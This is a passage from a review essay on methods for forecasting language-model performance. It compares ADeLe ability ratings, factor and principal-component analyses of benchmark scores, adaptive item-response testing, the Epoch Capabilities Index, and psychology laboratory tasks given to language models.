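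| Model | Demand ratings, familiar tasks | Demand ratings, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks | One difficulty rating, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

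AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.14 from familiar tasks to new benchmarks for the six reasoning models, and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the other nine. The demand ratings' AUROC advantage over the fine-tuned Llama almost disappeared for o1 and the largest distilled model. For two of the distilled models, GPT-4o's single difficulty rating ranked the questions slightly better than all 19 ratings together. The demand ratings still gave much more accurate probabilities. For o1, their calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.015, compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned Llama.

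Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the data. The benchmarks contain few questions hard enough for the best models to fail, and some have combinations of demands that occur nowhere else. They expect wider coverage to make forecasts as accurate for new benchmarks as for familiar ones. But a shortage of hard questions cannot be the whole explanation. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model failed 44% of the questions, which gave plenty of failures to learn from, and its AUROC still dropped from 0.81 to 0.68. GPT-4o failed only 29%, and its AUROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.83. The successes and failures of reasoning models seem to carry over less well from one benchmark to another than those of other models, which matters because the strongest current models are reasoning models.

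### How much the cognitive ratings add

A skeptic could suspect that the predictions depend mostly on atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not cognitive abilities. Multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck, and long exercises offer more chances for error, whatever ability they test. The supplement reports how well the random forest predicts with only some of the ratings.

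| Ratings used | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All but atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

(The supplement seems to have swapped the labels "new tasks" and "new benchmarks" for the difficulty rating, since the caption of each table quotes ADeLe's result for the other setting. The two values are so close that this hardly matters.)

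On familiar tasks, the three non-cognitive ratings alone achieve about 70% of the full set's improvement over chance. Zhou and colleagues take this as a criticism of the benchmarks, which are supposed to measure ability but whose scores depend partly on question format and familiarity. Removing the three ratings lowers AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, because the other 16 contain much of the same information. Adding the 16 to the three raises AUROC by about 0.10 in every setting. The ratings of ability and knowledge therefore have incremental validity over the non-cognitive ones, but because the 16 include five knowledge scales, the gain can't be attributed to cognitive abilities alone.

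The full set of ratings beats the single difficulty rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks and on new ones, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where the gain would be most useful. Adding a rough classification of the task, such as summarizing or finding information, to the single rating narrows that 0.05 lead to less than 0.04. Zhou and colleagues describe ADeLe's advantage over such alternatives as large. That is fair for familiar tasks and for calibration, but generous for ranking questions from new benchmarks. The calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.04 for the full set and 0.09 for the single rating.

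The results also don't establish how many distinct abilities the scales capture. Six ratings predict performance on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19. They are unguessability, knowledge of mathematics and other formal sciences, logical reasoning, forming new concepts, picking out relevant information, and judging what one does and does not know. The last was the most informative rating overall, perhaps partly because it is close to a judgment of how easily one could get a question wrong. Zhou and colleagues picked the six using data from all the benchmarks, including those they later treated as new, so the 0.742 may be slightly too high. They also found that the most useful ratings differ between model families, and they argue for keeping the full set because another collection of benchmarks might depend on other demands.

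### Benchmark scores as the missing rival

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the company's own account of the work, says that benchmarks do not reliably predict outcomes on new tasks. The study does not properly test this claim. The competing methods make predictions from the text of a question, and none uses the model's scores on particular tasks. The only benchmark score in the comparison is the model's average over all the questions, which cannot rank the questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly.

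A forecaster with benchmark results would know more than that. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions in one task and 30% in another of the same size. A forecaster who gives every question its task's average score gets an AUROC of 0.81 across both tasks, despite having no way to tell which questions within a task are harder. ADeLe's 63 tasks vary a great deal in difficulty, so recognizing which tasks are hard could account for much of the 0.84 on familiar tasks. The study doesn't include a forecaster that uses only task scores, but the fine-tuned Llama partly substitutes for one because it can probably recognize a familiar task from its wording.

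A forecaster with no score for a new task could still use scores on similar tasks. In the ADeLe results, how new a "new benchmark" is therefore depends on how similar it is to the benchmarks used for training. Six of the 20 benchmarks, all about reasoning over time, come from a single collection, and another four come from one collection of exam questions. When a predictor forecasts results on one of these, it may have trained on similar benchmarks from the same collection.

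The study is better described as a way to get more information from benchmarks than as a comparison between benchmarks and cognitive tests, because its data are themselves benchmark results. ADeLe requires a model's answers to thousands of benchmark questions before it can make forecasts. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability profiles. The method adds a description of the questions that also applies to other material, and there is good evidence that this works better than learning from the questions' wording, at least for models that do not reason at length. It is still unclear whether the method would help a buyer choose between two models, because AUROC within one model does not measure how two models compare. The same caution applies to the workplace profiles that researchers have since built on the method, and to the extension to propensities that Zhou and colleagues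 suggest.

### Hand-built models and skill profiles

An earlier study by some of the same researchers used the ability profile itself to make forecasts. In *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation*, Burden and colleagues (2023) used Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which artificial agents solve problems modeled on experiments with animals. They specified how features of a task combine with abilities such as navigation and vision to produce success or failure. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's ability levels from its results, along with the uncertainty about each, and to predict how the agent would do on a new task.

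In this older approach, forecasts come only from the profile, so a good forecast is direct evidence for the profile. ADeLe's random forest is more flexible, but its forecasts don't provide such direct evidence. The older approach takes a lot of work, though. Zhou and colleagues point out that experts must build the model of each domain and describe the test items, which is practical for an arena with a few kinds of obstacle but hardly for thousands of questions on law and chemistry.

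Two studies from 2026 estimate profiles from the answers of many language models at once. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A small language model listed the skills each question needs, producing 13,276 different descriptions, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills. Three human annotators checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 84% of them by majority vote. A neural network then estimated every model's level on every skill. It also learned to estimate a question's difficulty from its text, so it could forecast how models would do on questions for which it had no results.

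The main comparison was with IRTNet, which describes each model with hundreds of numbers that have no assigned meaning. On questions already in the training data, IRTNet and the named skills both had an AUROC of 0.82. A standard statistical model from educational testing, which estimates a separate difficulty for each question from other models' answers, scored higher at 0.86, but it cannot handle questions that no model has answered. On new questions, IRTNet reached 0.75 and the named skills 0.72. Arda and colleagues expected the lower score, since their method lets a question depend only on the skills assigned to it. But their skill estimates hardly changed when they retrained the network from a different starting point (the correlation was 0.96), while IRTNet's numbers were different each time.

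The named skills did better at forecasting scores. Arda and colleagues averaged the forecasts for each model across a benchmark's new questions. On the mathematics questions, these averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet. On questions about following precise instructions, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.72. So a method can be worse at picking out failures but better at comparing models. However, both methods used the models' answers to other questions from the same benchmark, and a model's plain score on those questions would be a natural baseline. Although Arda and colleagues call the new questions out-of-distribution, they come from the same five benchmarks as the training data, which makes this test comparable to ADeLe's test on familiar tasks rather than its test on new benchmarks.

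*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts across benchmarks, but only within mathematics. The researchers defined 35 mathematical abilities, some of them areas of knowledge such as algebra and others thought processes such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model labeled the questions of three benchmarks with these abilities, and experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then estimated ability profiles for 41 models. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. This decline is smaller than ADeLe's, as one would expect when all the material is mathematics and two of the three benchmarks are versions of the same general exam. The researchers compared their method with what they call "trivial baselines", so the results provide little evidence on whether 35 abilities forecast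 better than a good general index.

These two studies' AUROC figures are not directly comparable with ADeLe's. Zhou and colleagues calculate AUROC for one model at a time. When researchers calculate it over the pooled answers of many models, distinguishing strong models from weak ones also raises a predictor's score.

General strength could also explain some of the evidence that the 35 abilities are real. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's estimate for an ability on one benchmark usually agreed with its estimate for the same ability on another (median rank correlation 0.66). But a model that is generally good at mathematics will get high estimates for most of the 35 abilities on every benchmark, which alone would make the estimates agree. To show that algebra and geometry are separate abilities, the researchers would need to find that algebra scores on one benchmark predict algebra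 scores on another better than they predict geometry scores.

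## Predicting left-out benchmarks from other benchmark scores

The ADeLe study left out an obvious way to forecast a model's results on a new benchmark: using its scores on other benchmarks. Those scores are of little use for predicting results on individual items, where ADeLe did well, but they are hard to beat for choosing between models. Researchers have measured how accurate these forecasts are by hiding scores on one task and predicting them from scores on the rest. Their studies don't compare benchmark scores with separate cognitive tests, so they don't show whether a cognitive test could predict the hidden scores better.

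### Accuracy on the line

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers that differed in design, size, amount of training data and length of training. They tested each one on new pictures from the same source as its training data, and on pictures from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the classifiers usually lay close to a straight line.

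| Familiar pictures | New pictures | Classifiers | Variance the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of everyday objects | A second collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A second collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
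| Wildlife photos, classifiers first trained on ImageNet | Photos from cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, classifiers trained from scratch | Photos from cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy often fell on the new pictures, but accuracy on the old pictures predicted how much. The fit is this close only on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.

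Miller and colleagues also found cases where the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data didn't hold. Classifiers that detected tumors in breast tissue images from familiar hospitals with 95% accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Adding random grain to ordinary photos also weakened the relationship.

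*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the correlation can even become negative, meaning that classifiers that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. Wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to cause this. For a simple kind of classifier, the paper also proved conditions under which the error on new data must be large.

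These results concern new pictures and new settings but not new tasks. A tumor detector, for example, still has to detect tumors. Miller and colleagues also had to test many classifiers on the new pictures before anyone could draw the line and use it to forecast another classifier's accuracy. Most of the language-model studies have the same limitation.

### The general factor

Language models that do well on one task tend to do well on different ones. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that the same is true of people taking mental tests. They describe such patterns with factors, which are unobserved quantities inferred from the correlations between scores. A general factor influences every test.

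David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for such a factor in language models in a 2024 study that Kearns summarizes. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The average correlation between scores on different tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate abilities like those in a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but a statistical model with these divisions did not fit the data acceptably. The model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialized knowledge.

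This is some evidence against applying a list of human abilities to language models. It is weaker evidence against cognitive tests, because the scores came from benchmarks whose makers did not try to isolate single abilities. Benchmarks that each mix reading, knowledge and reasoning will correlate with one another.

Model size accounts for a large part of the general factor but not all of it, although Kearns argues that the factor is a stand-in for size. In Kearns's data, which cover 4,395 models, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. That factor rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), but size explained only 47% of its variation. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, since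 it leaves out the amount of training data. Whether the factor is size or something else matters less for forecasting than for claims that a test measures reasoning or another particular ability.

### Three numbers per model

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used these correlations to build a forecasting method. To predict how larger models would score on a task, researchers had usually plotted scores against computing power within one model family, often with only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 models from 21 families. Their method has five steps.

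1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Theirs had eight benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, grade-school mathematics and programming.
2. Find the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and the third does the same for what is left after that.
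3. Describe each model by its values on these three components instead of its eight scores.
4. Choose a target task and fit an S-shaped curve that converts the three values into a score on that task, using only the weaker models.
5. Use the curve to forecast the scores of the stronger models.

The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance in the benchmark scores, and the three together captured about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly emphasizes programming.

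Step 4 multiplies each of the three values by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a number *z*, and forecasts a score of 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). If *z* starts at −4 and rises by one from each model to the next, the first three models score 2%, 5% and 12%, and the next three score 27%, 50% and 73%. With the right curve, the first three scores are enough to forecast the next three. Someone who saw only the first three scores and didn't know the curve might think that models could hardly do the task, and the later scores would look like a sudden jump.

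Researchers had called several such jumps "emergent" abilities, meaning that they appear abruptly at a certain scale. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four of these tasks: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and forecast the performance of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models and dropped the mathematics benchmark from the predictors, because the forecasts would otherwise have been too easy. Forecasts based on the three components had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves before testing them on 20 newly released models, including one with 405 billion parameters,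 and the curves predicted the new models' performance well.

Ruan and colleagues also used ordinary benchmark scores to forecast scores on two agent benchmarks, which test models that act over many rounds instead of giving one answer. The strongest models scored close to the forecasts, and programming scores received a large weight on both benchmarks. This is a bigger change of task than going from one question-and-answer benchmark to another, but the evidence is thin. There were only three forecasts for held-out models, covering GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. Ruan and colleagues also could not compare these with forecasts based on computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the necessary figures.

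### Nineteen subtasks left out in turn

Kearns criticizes principal component analysis for treating all differences in scores as differences in ability, including any caused by one benchmark's odd wording or answer format. Factor analysis separates the part of each score that depends on shared abilities from the part specific to that test. Kearns therefore expected factors to generalize better to new tasks, and built a version of factor analysis in which a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores.

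The data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which early language models did no better than the average human rater. Kearns's data covered 19 subtasks, including recognizing sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and used the other 18 to estimate five abilities for each of the 4,395 models. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden subtask to estimate how much weight each ability should get, and used those weights to forecast the scores of the top 20%.

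| Forecast from | Average squared error, all 19 subtasks | Without the "temporal sequences" subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factors that account for model size | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

(The errors are on a stretched scale that also corrects for guessing, so they are not percentage points.)

Forecasts from other subtasks beat forecasts from size on all 19 subtasks, which is good evidence that benchmark scores contain useful information beyond parameter count. The comparison between the first two methods is much less clear. Factors did better on 12 subtasks and worse on seven, and about 70% of their total advantage came from temporal sequences, a subtask that all three methods forecast badly. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at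 least this large about 64% of the time). That calculation treats the two sets of errors as if they came from unrelated tasks. A subtask-by-subtask comparison suits the design better and gives a *p* of about 0.18, still well short of significance. Kearns's claim that the new method generalizes better is plausible but unproven.

The hidden subtasks were also less new than Kearns's term "out-of-distribution" suggests. All 19 subtasks come from one benchmark and use multiple-choice questions, and the forecaster already had the scores of four-fifths of the models on the hidden subtask. The 4,395 models are not independent either. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models.

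### One capability or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, predicted each benchmark score from the average of a model's other scores, the simplest forecast and one Kearns did not try. The study used newer models and more varied benchmarks than Kearns did, with scores from a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Zhu calls four of the 12 benchmarks economic. In one of these, GDPval, judges compare models' work on paid professional tasks. The others test agents on jobs such as operating a computer by typed commands or handling a bank's customer requests. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting for how long it reasons.

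Zhu first used factor analysis to look for structure in the scores. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variation in this first factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the size of this drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations. The data supported just one factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

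Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and forecast its scores from the other 11. To avoid leaking information, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being forecast.

| Forecast from | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Mean of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
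| First factor only | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

A plain mean predicts most of the differences between models. Three factors do slightly better, lowering the squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth, and it hardly changed when Zhu kept only one configuration per model. The first factor alone did surprisingly poorly, perhaps because, as Zhu notes, the data determine its direction only weakly. The mean is the stronger single index and the fairer baseline.

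The gain depends on the forecasting method. Zhu obtained it with ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a similar linear method also showed it. With two methods that combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. But the tree methods also had larger errors than ridge regression when forecasting from the mean alone, and 96 configurations are few for methods that don't assume the shape of a relationship in advance. Both facts favor the linear result. Still, Zhu's plan did not specify a method, so the result is less certain than its interval suggests.

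### How the two tests can disagree

Three factors forecast better than one index, even though the data support only one factor. These results are compatible because the two tests set very different standards. Zhu's rule for counting factors compares the real data with random data of the same size. The 12 benchmarks have 12 units of variance in total, of which the first dimension accounts for 9.53 and the second for 0.91. To count as a factor, the second would have had to exceed 1.57, a level that random data reach only about 5% of the time.

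The rule is especially strict when one dimension dominates. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 units of variance, which left only 2.47 for the other 11, and the second would have had to account for nearly two-thirds of that to pass. A dimension can fall far short of this threshold and still improve a forecast. For example, if a few models are much better at using tools than their average scores suggest, they add little to the total variance, but a forecaster who knows about them will make smaller errors on every benchmark that requires tools.

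The three factors also improved forecasts of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. So the 12 benchmarks contain information that a single mean leaves out, but the lower forecasting error on the economic benchmarks doesn't show that this information is specifically economic.

Zhu also left out only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three remained among the predictors. Two of the four belong to the same family of tests, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. A third, Terminal-Bench v2.1, is closely related to Terminal-Bench Hard, which remained available as a predictor because Zhu classified it as scientific coding. Predicting a benchmark from a closely related one is much easier than predicting professional work from academic questions. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been a stricter test.

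Hiring research suggests that benchmarks resembling the work should predict performance better than general ones, and a little direct evidence supports this. Zhu describes a 2026 study in which Wan and colleagues built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared how well these and generic benchmarks predicted GDPval scores. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well as the generic ones. But the study covered only ten models, too few to measure such differences precisely.

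### Forecasting 112 tasks from 16 questions

In April 2026, Krumdick and colleagues tried to forecast performance on many tasks at the lowest possible cost. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. The chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Their version has one general ability that matters for every question and additional abilities that matter more for some questions than for others.

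Fifty-five models answered all the questions, and their answers were used to estimate how difficult each question was. Each new model then answered questions one at a time. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's abilities and chose the question expected to reveal the most about performance on the target tasks. The average prediction error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 answers and below 6 after 128.

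That is close to what direct testing achieves. In a separate experiment on single tasks, 16 well-chosen questions from the task itself gave an average error of about 5.5 points, and 128 gave about 3.4. Any method would show some error, because Krumdick and colleagues measured the true scores on only 128 questions per task.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the number needed depends greatly on which questions the program picks. Some questions used 60 times as many tokens as others. Random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens to get the error below 7 points. Choosing the most informative questions reduced this to 141,000, and choosing those with the most information per token reduced it to 22,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens worked poorly, because they gave too little information about ability.

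With only 16 answers, a version with a single ability did about as well as the version with several, which predicted better once it had more answers. When the questions were chosen in advance, a regression trained separately for each target task did better than both, but only with 1,024 answers. It seems that a few answers can show how strong a model is in general, but that finding its particular strengths takes more.

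The method works impressively well for existing benchmarks, but it can't forecast scores on a task that no model has tried. Nearly all the tasks were short and had clear right answers, and the main experiment left out reasoning models. A small trial with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight held-out tasks found no significant loss of accuracy.

### A general index in current use

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes a widely used general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare models released years apart. A simple mean of scores can't, because those models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative when every new model scores nearly 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks by using models tested on more than one of them to work out which benchmarks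 are harder.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The method resembles item response theory, with entire benchmarks in place of single questions. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score is 27% for a model at 140, 50% at 150 and 73% at 160. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value.

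The index can also be related to results of a different kind. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. (The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.)

The index has two limits as a forecasting tool. First, its curves describe scores that Epoch AI already has. If no model has been tested on a benchmark, the index can suggest which models will do best but not what they will score, because the benchmark's difficulty isn't yet known. Second, one number can't show how a model's ability varies between fields. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.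 A model might have 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

### What a cognitive test has to beat

In Zhu's data, the mean of a model's other benchmark scores explained 77% of the variance in a hidden economic benchmark, a correlation of about 0.88. A cognitive test that correlated 0.75 with the same benchmark could still add little to this prediction. If the test also correlated 0.80 with the mean, adding it would explain only 0.6 percentage points more of the variance, by the formula for incremental validity. If it correlated 0.60 with the mean, the gain would be nearly 8 points. A useful cognitive test therefore has to distinguish between models with similar benchmark averages.

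Benchmark scores can also be combined in better ways than taking their mean. Several factors extracted from the same scores explained 81% of the variance and required no further testing. A convincing study would add the cognitive test to such a forecast and report how much the error fell, with an uncertainty interval, for models not used to fit it. It should repeat the comparison among models released within a few months of each other, because a forecast that mostly separates old models from new ones doesn't help a buyer choose among current models.

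The results for benchmarks may still overstate how well they predict, because the predictors and the hidden benchmark are similar kinds of tests. They often share a format, such as multiple choice, and tend to use short tasks that a program can grade. On Zhu's leaderboard, one operator ran all 12 benchmarks with the same software, so a model that handled this software badly could lose points on many of them. Developers also know which benchmarks buyers look at. Epoch AI says that developers can optimize their models for particular benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of openly released models do this more aggressively.

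All of these influences can raise correlations between benchmarks without making a model better at other work. If a developer trains a model heavily on exam-style questions, its scores on ten exam-style benchmarks will correctly predict a high score on the eleventh. Those scores may be much less useful for predicting how it handles an office's unsorted documents. Zhu similarly notes that both of the study's tests use only leaderboard scores and leave open how models perform on realistic professional tasks.

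A cognitive test made from new material in an unusual format shares fewer of these influences. It could predict a hidden benchmark less accurately than the index does and still better predict how models perform on unfamiliar work. It could also be worse at both. More benchmark scores can't show which is true, just as more images from the familiar hospitals could not have shown which of the 95% accurate tumor detectors would fail at the new one.

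## Psychology laboratory tasks given to language models

Psychologists use short, artificial tasks to isolate mental processes such as holding information in mind or ignoring a distraction. These tasks differ greatly from benchmark questions, so they might reveal differences between models that a general index misses. The counselor in Cronbach and Meehl's example could predict behavior in a new situation because earlier research had linked anxiety to many kinds of behavior. A tester who measures a model's "working memory" can use human research to make similar predictions only if results that correlate in people also correlate in models.

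In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 laboratory tasks and compared the results with published human data.

### Thirteen tasks in text form

The models belong to 23 families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and have between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Hou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by area of psychology.

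| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span (repeat digits forward or backward), n-back, operation span (check equations, then recall letters) |
| Cognitive control | Stroop, flanker (report the center symbol and ignore its neighbors), go/no-go (respond to one color only) |
| Episodic memory | Recalling a word list, recognizing studied words among related ones, remembering who said what |
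| Social reasoning | False belief, questions about what one person thinks another person thinks |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence in an answer, betting on an answer |

In the 2-back version of the n-back task, the model sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter two positions earlier. After G and V, the correct answer for a lowercase *g* is "match", because case doesn't count. A second V instead would be a lure, meaning a letter that matches a recent one but not the one two positions earlier.

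In the Stroop task, people see a color word in colored ink and name the ink color. If the word RED is in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but the habit of reading the word interferes. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written color label, so a model might get the word RED with the label blue. The false-belief stories follow the Sally-Anne story, in which a character is wrong about where an object is. In the matching true-belief stories, the character knows where it is.

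### Human effects with different errors

People make more false alarms on lures than on ordinary letters, and more Stroop errors when the word and the color conflict. On average, the models show both effects, but the sizes are very different from those in people. A study that checked only the direction of the effects would miss this difference and conclude that the models behave like people.

| Measure | People | Models | Gap, all 54 models | Gap, nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
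|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary letters, 2-back | 0.071 | 0.328 | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Accuracy lost to conflict, Stroop | 0.051 | 0.371 | +0.32 | +0.04 |
| Forward minus backward accuracy, digit span | 0.047 | 0.419 | +0.37 | +0.15 |
| Accuracy on false-belief stories | 0.983 | 0.772 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.714 | 0.573 | −0.14 | −0.03 |

On the 2-back task, the models answered "match" to about a third of the ordinary letters that didn't match. They answered "match" only 5 percentage points more often to real matches than to lures, compared with 37 points for people. The excess of false alarms remained when Hou and colleagues excluded sixteen models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Poor memory is an unlikely cause, because the earlier letters stayed visible in the prompt. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Hu and Lewis, which found that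 models can fail n-back tasks because they misunderstand the instructions.

In the Stroop task, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when word and color conflicted. They answered with the word instead of the color on 38% of those items, compared with 4% for people. Larger models did much better on this task, although nine models are too few for a precise estimate. The gap in n-back false alarms did not appear to shrink with model size, but the 95% interval for the larger models is wide (0.10 to 0.64).

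A model's score on a laboratory task may not predict its performance even on a longer version of the same task. According to Neuroscience News, a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study by Patel and colleagues tested models on the Stroop task using lists of color words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did badly on long lists. These models are more than a year old.

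A model's confidence could help predict its performance on individual items and show users which answers to check. Stated confidence was a poor guide, with an AUROC of 0.57. Hou and colleagues also examined the probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers. These were a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the same kind of questions in the 41 models for which they had enough probability data.

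The betting task shows that a laboratory task can easily measure the wrong thing. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, including one that classified 87% of the items correctly and always bet low. Hou and colleagues reran the task with the bets labeled A and B, using both ways of assigning the letters, and 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Most of the constant betting seems to reflect a preference for a label, so it is weak evidence of whether the models can judge their own answers.

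### Forecasting an unfamiliar model family

If "working memory" means the same thing for models as for people, a model's digit span and operation span should help predict its n-back score, even after controlling for the model's general ability. Hou and colleagues tested this prediction for every task.

1. Set aside one model family, such as all the Gemma models.
2. Choose a task to forecast, such as n-back. Use the average scores of the other 22 families to find the main component of the remaining 12 tasks, meaning the weighted sum on which the families differ most.
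3. Fit a formula that forecasts n-back scores from this component alone.
4. Fit a second formula that also uses the average of the tasks in the same group (here, digit span and operation span), after removing the part that the main component already predicts.
5. Forecast the n-back scores of the family set aside with both formulas, and compare the errors.
6. Repeat for all 23 families and 13 tasks.

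This is a test of incremental validity, meaning whether adding the group average improves forecasts based on a general score alone. Adding it lowered the typical error from 1.563 to 1.515, or by 3.02%. The 95% interval runs from −5.85% to 6.01%, so the group average may have made the forecasts slightly better or slightly worse.

Hou and colleagues then tested whether the psychological groups forecast better than arbitrary ones. They ran the forecast with all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two, and 14.62% did at least as well as the psychological groups. By the usual standard, that figure would have to be below 5% to count as evidence for the groups. Grouping the tasks by answer format lowered the error by 4.63%, slightly more than grouping them by ability, but that gain is just as uncertain.

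A test may find nothing because it is too weak, so Hou and colleagues checked theirs on simulated data. Among 345 people who did five of the tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.16 higher within groups than between them. Hou and colleagues generated 100 sets of scores with grouping of about this strength. In 97 of them, at most 5% of the random groupings matched the true one, so the comparison with random groupings would very probably have detected groups as strong as the human ones. The interval for the change in error is much less informative, since it excluded zero in only 26 of the 100 simulations.

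This is fairly good evidence that the models' scores do not form these groups as strongly as people's scores do, though the analysis could have missed weaker groups. A direct comparison of the correlations also suggests this. Among the models, tasks from the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks from different groups, but the difference between people and models is uncertain, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.37. The groups are also uncertain in people, because in another human sample, with three of the tasks, the within-group correlation was lower than the others under one way of scoring.

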